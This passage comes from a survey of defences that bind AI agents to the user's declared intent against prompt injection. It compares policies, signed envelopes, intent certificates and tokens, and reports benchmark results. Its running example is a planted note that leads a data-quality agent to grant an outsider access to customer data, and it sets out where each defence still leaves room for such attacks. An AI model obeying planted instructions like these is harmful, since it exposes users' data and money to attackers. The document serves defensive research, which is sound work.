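Each new policy adds another set to this intersection, which can shrink it but never enlarge it. Omnigent gives the agent tools to view and add policies, but none to edit, disable or remove them, and the user must approve any addition. If an injection causes the agent to propose a policy that permits audit grants, the original denial still blocks the grant even if the user approves the new policy.

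This protection works only if the original policy contains the denial. If the user asks the agent to "run the quality check and complete any related audit steps", the draft could treat the grant tool in any of three ways.

| Verdict on grants in the approved draft | What happens when the agent follows the planted note |
|---|---|
| Denied | Omnigent blocks the grant |
| Consent-required | Omnigent pauses, and the user has to recognise the attack |
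| Permitted | The grant goes through without an alarm |

In the last case, the rule that one denial wins doesn't help, because no policy denies the grant. The rule does make the mistake easier to correct, since the user can keep the first policy and add another that denies grants.

Databricks demonstrated its own software, which is still in alpha, with one attack and a correctly drafted policy, so the demonstration doesn't show how often users would notice a draft that is too broad. Databricks also reported no rates for drafting errors or mistaken approvals. Approving one policy at the start is less tiring than approving every action, and a policy for three tools is short enough to read. A user may find it harder to check a policy for dozens of tools, especially if they don't know what each tool does.

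If the user changes the task mid-session, the agent may already have read the planted note when it drafts the revised intent, so the user's approval is the only safeguard.

Even a narrow policy controls which actions run, but not the data that passes through them. For example, the planted note could get the agent to copy customer records into its summary. Omnigent would ask the person to approve the post as usual, and they would have to spot the records in the text. Sinha and Zaharia therefore recommend combining the intent with other policies, such as one that blocks personal data.

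### Bounded Agents: an intent that only restricts

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) requires whoever starts the session to declare the intent in advance, rather than letting the agent's model derive it while working. The surrounding software signs the intent and the agent's permissions together in a record called an envelope. The declared intent, Ψ, contains a description of the task, the permitted resources and types of action, and any prohibited resources.

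The agent also has a scope, *S*, which is the set of permissions it holds whatever the task. Let *R*(*S*) and *A*(*S*) be the resources and action types that the scope permits, and let *R*_Ψ and *A*_Ψ be those that the intent permits. Muruaga's proposition is that if

*R*_Ψ ⊆ *R*(*S*) and *A*_Ψ ⊆ *A*(*S*),

then for every action *a*,

Admit_Ψ(*a*) ⇒ Admit_S(*a*)

In other words, the scope admits every action that the intent admits. The proof takes three steps:

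1. Suppose the intent admits *a*. Then the resource that *a* affects is in *R*_Ψ, and its action type is in *A*_Ψ.
2. Because *R*_Ψ is contained in *R*(*S*) and *A*_Ψ is contained in *A*(*S*), the scope permits that resource and that type.
3. The scope therefore admits *a*.

The software checks the two inclusions when it creates the envelope. The scope can also restrict classes of data, such as confidential records. The proof does not cover these restrictions. The software checks them separately, and an action must pass every check.

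The proposition covers single actions, but the scope also contains a list, *X*, of pairs of action types that may not occur in the same session. For example, an agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to send external email, but not to do both. A declared intent can lift some of these bans. If *O*(Ψ) is the set of pairs for which the intent explicitly authorises both action types, the list that applies is

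*X*_eff = *X* \ *O*(Ψ)

A broader intent can therefore loosen this check, even though it adds no resource or action type to the scope. An injection cannot exploit this during the session, because *O*(Ψ) is fixed before the session starts. But if the data-quality agent's scope prohibits combining "read" and "grant access", an intent that lists both would remove that protection.

One of Muruaga's tests used the 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks. The full list of pairs blocked all of them, but 39.9% succeeded when Muruaga removed one pair directly from the policy. An intent that lifted the same pair would leave the software with the same shorter list.

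### Attacks that overlap with the declared intent

Muruaga also tested the design on AgentDojo as if the attacker fully controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the tool calls needed for the attack. The test measures what the permissions stop once the model has failed, so the age of the model matters less than in most injection tests.

| Type of attack | Success without protection | Success with Bounded Agents |
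|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the category | 0% |
| Deleting or destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Attacks succeeded in 18 of the 609 combinations of task and attack. In 14 of these, the user's task also needed the type of action the attacker used, which Muruaga calls intent overlap. Twelve of those 14 attacks created a calendar event. The software sorted the 32 tools in the office setting into eight action types, so an intent that permits one kind of writing may permit others.

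The data-quality task could have the same problem. Suppose the declared intent permits two action types, "read" and "write", and two resources, the customers table and the dashboard. If the software checks types and resources separately, this allows four combinations:

| | Customers table | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Needed | Not needed |
| Write | Not needed | Needed |

If the software treats a change to access rights as a "write", the attacker's grant is a "write" on the customers table and passes. Muruaga's design has an optional map of the resources permitted for each action type. The map could limit "read" to the table and "write" to the dashboard, which would block the grant.

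The restrictions also blocked ordinary work. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo combinations, the agent's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive actions. Muruaga assumes in both AgentDojo tests that the declared intent comes from the real task, so neither test measures what happens when someone declares an intent that is too broad.

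### Intent certificates

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) derives a new intent from each request instead of one per session. A gateway between the agent and its tools turns the user's authenticated message into a short-lived "intent certificate". Emails, web pages, tool outputs and stored memories cannot supply text for the certificate. It records the permitted and prohibited types of action, limits on resources and effects, a confidence level and an expiry time.

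The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover, then checks the arguments and likely effect of each call. If the user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50, the gateway should reject an entry for 2,350. If a call goes beyond what the certificate allows, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify. Otherwise, the gateway may run the call or save it as a draft for a person to review.

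The paper distinguishes two guarantees that are easy to confuse. The first is that the certificate never allows a call that the agent's standing permissions prohibit:

Allow_certificate(*a*) ⇒ Allow_permissions(*a*)

This always holds, because the gateway requires every call to pass both checks. The second is that the agent stays within the user's request. This holds only if two further conditions are met:

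- The certificate is at least as narrow as the request. Formally, if *G*(*u*) is the correct set of limits for request *u*, every limit in the certificate must be at least as strict as the matching limit in *G*(*u*).
- Each tool does no more than the gateway expects.

If either condition fails, only the first guarantee remains. Suppose the data-quality agent's permissions are {read customers, read payroll, post summary, grant access}, the user authorised only {read customers, post summary}, and a faulty certificate allows {read customers, post summary, grant access}. The certificate narrows the agent's permissions by removing the payroll table, but it still allows the attacker's grant.

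Zhu and Wang's tests suggest that models often fail to write certificates that are narrow enough. They gave three open-weight models 55 requests each and compared the certificates with reference versions they had written themselves. They also ran 34 tasks three times, with each model writing the certificates and planning the tool calls.

| Model | Correct type of action | Correct resource limits | Unsafe drafts accepted |
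|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 58% | 16 of 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 18% | 6 of 66 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 78% | 18% | 18 of 66 |

The models usually recognised what kind of action the user wanted but often left out the limits on it. In the second test, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests. In 24 of them, the agent tried to create an entry with a larger amount than the user had specified. The other 16 involved misleading tool descriptions. In most of the 24 cases, the certificate contained no resource or effect limits, although the paper gives the number of such certificates as 24 in one place and 15 in another.

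None of the unsafe drafts took effect, but the certificates may not be the reason. The underlying software, OpenPort, already turns risky changes into drafts, and it prevented every unsafe execution in a scripted test without certificates. Zhu and Wang did not run the three models without certificates for comparison.

The agents also completed none of the 108 ordinary tasks outright. They produced a reviewable draft in 36 and made a malformed tool call in 67. A reviewer in this test would have received 40 unsafe drafts and 36 legitimate ones. Attacks would be much rarer in most deployments, but a person would still have to reject each unsafe draft.

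Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded runs with stricter rules for reading and enforcing the limits. The number of unsafe drafts accepted fell from 40 to 0, and the number of legitimate ones fell from 36 to 15. They wrote the rules after examining the failures, so the rules might work less well on new attacks.

For a task with several stages, they recommend a separate certificate for each stage. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one they choose, the first certificate should allow only searching and displaying. The gateway should issue the second certificate, which allows deletion, after the user has chosen a record. This prevents a planted note from triggering a deletion during the search, but the user has to make another decision.

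### Following a signed intent

Zhu and Wang's gateway keeps its certificates on the server, and the agent refers to them by an identifier. When the intent is sent between agents or companies, the recipient needs another way to check it, such as a digital signature. The signer computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed.

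*Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) proposes signed "intent tokens" for agents. The tokens extend OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for letting software act on a user's behalf. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025) sets out the design as an Internet-Draft, a working document that people can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The draft is one person's proposal and has no status as a standard. The version dated December 2025 expired on 4 July 2026.

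The draft gives the example of a system that repairs vulnerable software. A supervisor agent delegates to a planner, which delegates to a patcher. An intent token for the patcher would pass through these stages:

1. **Registration.** The operator registers each agent with an authorization server. The server stores a checksum of the agent's system prompt, tools and model settings. A checksum is a short code that changes if any of those inputs change. The server also stores the approved workflow, including the order of the steps and which of them need human approval.
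2. **Delegation.** When the patcher needs to change some code, a software library running alongside it recomputes its checksum. The library asks the server for a token and reports the chain of agents and the steps completed so far.
3. **Checking.** The server compares the checksum with the registered one. If workflow checks are on, it also confirms that the patcher may carry out this step and that all required earlier steps and approvals are complete.
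4. **Signing.** The server signs a token that names the patcher, its permissions, the service it may contact, and the workflow and step. The token also contains short codes computed from the delegation chain and the completed steps. The draft recommends an expiry time of five minutes.
5. **Use.** The patcher presents the token to the service that hosts the code. The service validates the token before making the change.

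If the patcher's prompt, tools or settings have changed, the server refuses to issue a token and should log the event. The operator must register the new version before the patcher can continue. The server also refuses a step if the patcher has skipped a step or approval required before it. The token also contains the patcher's public key, so another agent that copies the token cannot use it without the matching private key.

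These checks block some ways of widening the reference. An attacker who rewrites the system prompt or a tool description after registration changes the checksum. An agent that invents an "audit" step cannot get a token for it if the registered workflow has no such step.

The token protects less of the user's intent than its name suggests, for four reasons:

- **It does not contain the request.** The contents that the draft lists for the token identify a registered workflow and step, but they don't include the user's own words. A service can check that "apply patch" is an approved step, but cannot tell which patch the user wanted.
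- **Workflow checks are optional.** They are off by default. Without them, the token need not name a workflow or a step, so it proves which agent is acting but says little about the task.
- **An injection does not change the checksum.** The planted note arrives in a tool output, and the data-quality agent's prompt, tools and settings stay the same. The agent therefore still passes the identity check after it has read the note.
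- **The server relies on reports from the client.** The library beside the agent supplies the list of completed steps. Goswami's design treats this library as trusted and tamper-proof, so a compromised library could report an approval that never happened.

Goswami reports that a prototype blocked every threat request in the tested scenarios, and leaves the full evaluation to a later publication. The scenarios came from Goswami's own threat model, so the result shows that the checks can work as designed, but not how they would perform against independent attackers.

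The draft also records delegation without requiring each agent to have fewer permissions than the one before. The server should check that the chain of agents is valid, but none of the checks it must make before signing compares the patcher's permissions with the planner's. Muruaga handles this differently. When agent *i* − 1 delegates to agent *i*, the new scope is

*S*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ₋₁ ⊓ *S*_role(*i*)

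The operation ⊓ keeps only the resources, action types and data classes that both scopes permit, and combines their lists of prohibited pairs. The software then signs the narrower envelope. An injection that takes over the patcher cannot use a permission the planner lacked.

### Signing the facts behind an action

A signed workflow step shows that the agent is allowed to take an action, but not that the reason for taking it is true. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes a system, prototyped as the Zero-Trust Action Hub, in which outside sources confirm the facts.

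The agent first declares the high-risk action it is requesting. The hub replies with a random identifier and a list of facts that the agent must prove. To release new software, for example, the agent needs three signed statements, on the automated tests, the code review and the security scan. The source of each statement signs it together with the identifier and an expiry time. The hub rejects the request if a signature is invalid, a statement is missing or has expired, or an identifier belongs to a different request. Otherwise it applies a fixed rule, such as requiring two reviewers' approval and no serious vulnerabilities.

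Salfeld-Nebgen does not apply the hub to prompt injection in the data-quality task, but the hub could expose the planted note's false claim. The operator could require the compliance department to confirm, before any outside grant, that an audit is under way and that the address belongs to the auditor. The agent might believe the note, and a judge might accept the reasoning, but the compliance department would have no record of such an audit.

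This works only for actions that the operator has marked as high-risk and for facts that a reliable source can confirm. The hub checks who signed a statement, not whether it is true. The agent declares the intent, and Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the declaration may not match the person's goal. An attacker could get the agent to request a real grant to a real auditor, and the hub would approve it if the facts were confirmed, even though the user never asked for it.

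| Design | What the signature covers | Who signs | When it expires | Response to a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent token (Goswami) | The agent's identity and permissions, the delegation chain and, optionally, the workflow step | Authorization server | After about five minutes | Refuses to issue a token |
| Signed facts (Salfeld-Nebgen) | One fact, its source and the identifier of the declared action | Each outside source | At a time stated in each statement | Rejects the action |
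| Session envelope (Muruaga) | The task description, the agent's permissions and their limits | The software that enforces the permissions | At a time set for the session | Denies the action |

### The objection to "verified" intent

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that no system can verify a user's intent. They separate two questions that a monitor might ask before an action:

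- **Does the action follow the rules?** A payment is either within the budget or over it. The system can check this beforehand and confirm it afterwards.
- **Is the action what the user wanted?** Intent has no formal definition, and nobody can observe it directly. User feedback is imperfect evidence, because people judge a decision partly by how it turned out.

They conclude that a system can only estimate whether an action matches the user's intent. The word "verified" is misleading because it implies that someone can confirm the match. They recommend that systems give a yes-or-no result for the rules and a separate estimate for intent, clearly labelled as uncertain. The system should require more confidence before actions that are hard to reverse.

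Bhatia and Neuman's main example is Verifiable Intent, an open standard for purchases by AI agents that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. They say the standard cryptographically binds the amount, the merchant and the time window to the user's authorisation. It also includes the user's open-ended instructions, but does not present them as cryptographically enforceable. They consider the engineering sound but object to the name because it could lead auditors, regulators and users to think that the system has confirmed what the user meant.

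Suppose a user authorises an agent to spend up to $200 at a particular shop on "a good waterproof jacket for hiking". The signed limits can block a $250 purchase or a purchase from another shop, but they can't be used to check whether a $190 fashion raincoat is what the user wanted. If a planted product review persuades the agent to buy the raincoat, the purchase still falls within the signed limits.

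The objection is right about cases like the raincoat, but some judgments about intent are less doubtful than others. When a user asks for a quality check and a summary, a monitor can infer with near certainty that the user did not want a stranger to have access to customer data. Estimates of intent are least reliable when the request is vague, which is also when an attacker has the most room to act.

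Rules are also harder to separate from intent when a model extracts them from a request, because they are then an estimate of what the user meant. A user who types a $200 limit, by contrast, has set the rule directly. In Zhu and Wang's tests, models got the resource limits right in only 18% to 58% of requests. A gateway that checks against extracted limits can give a definite yes or no and still enforce the wrong limits. A system should therefore record whether the user stated each limit or a model inferred it.

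Estimates of intent are also hard to pass between companies. Bhatia and Neuman argue that if one company's agent sends another a 90% confidence score, the recipient can't interpret it without the conversation behind it. Sending the conversation might expose private information. The recipient can check a signed spending limit without the conversation, so limits suit delegation better than scores do.

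### Why origin and integrity still matter

Bhatia and Neuman still include signed user intent in the architecture they propose, alongside permissions that narrow with each delegation and checks that run outside the model. A signature can establish which text a user approved and whether it has changed since, though not what the user meant. This helps with several of the attacks on references described earlier.

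- **Planted memory.** In the experiment with false company policies, the agents could not distinguish the attacker's document from genuine ones. A monitor that accepts only policies signed by the compliance department would reject the false one.
- **Rewritten summaries.** If software replaces "check and summarise" with "support the audit of this table", the new text will not match the user's signature. The monitor can reject it or ask the user to approve the change.
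- **Delegated tasks.** An instruction from one agent can reach the next as if it were a user's message. A signed copy of the original request would let the second agent's monitor compare the two. The copy has to contain the request, which the tokens in Goswami's draft do not.
- **Resets and investigations.** A signed request gives the operator a known statement to restore after an attack. It also helps to settle whether the user approved a disputed action.

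These benefits depend on signing the text before an attacker can influence it. If the agent reads the planted note, drafts a task description that includes the audit and then has the user sign it, the signature protects the attacker's version. Every later check will confirm that "support the audit" is authentic. Signing the user's original words avoids this, unless the user has pasted in the attacker's text.

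If the agent can sign with the user's key without asking the user, an injection can make it do so. The user's device or a separate approval service should therefore hold the key and display the text before signing. It must also show the limits that the monitor will enforce, because a user who approves "run the quality check" may not know that a model has translated it into permission to grant access.

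A signed intent is also harder to adjust when circumstances change. Bhatia and Neuman describe a user who asks an agent to secure a rental flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, and then the letting agency's agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly stops the transfer because the user authorised only the required documents, but the application fails and the user loses the deposit. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or decided to send the documents rather than lose the money.

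Bhatia and Neuman propose that the system explain such a trade-off to the user before abandoning the task. If the user chooses to send more documents, the system would need a new signed intent for that change. This keeps the decision with the user, but it fails if the user is asleep or offline. People who want agents to work unattended therefore have a reason to sign broad intents at the start, which cover more actions that an attacker could exploit.
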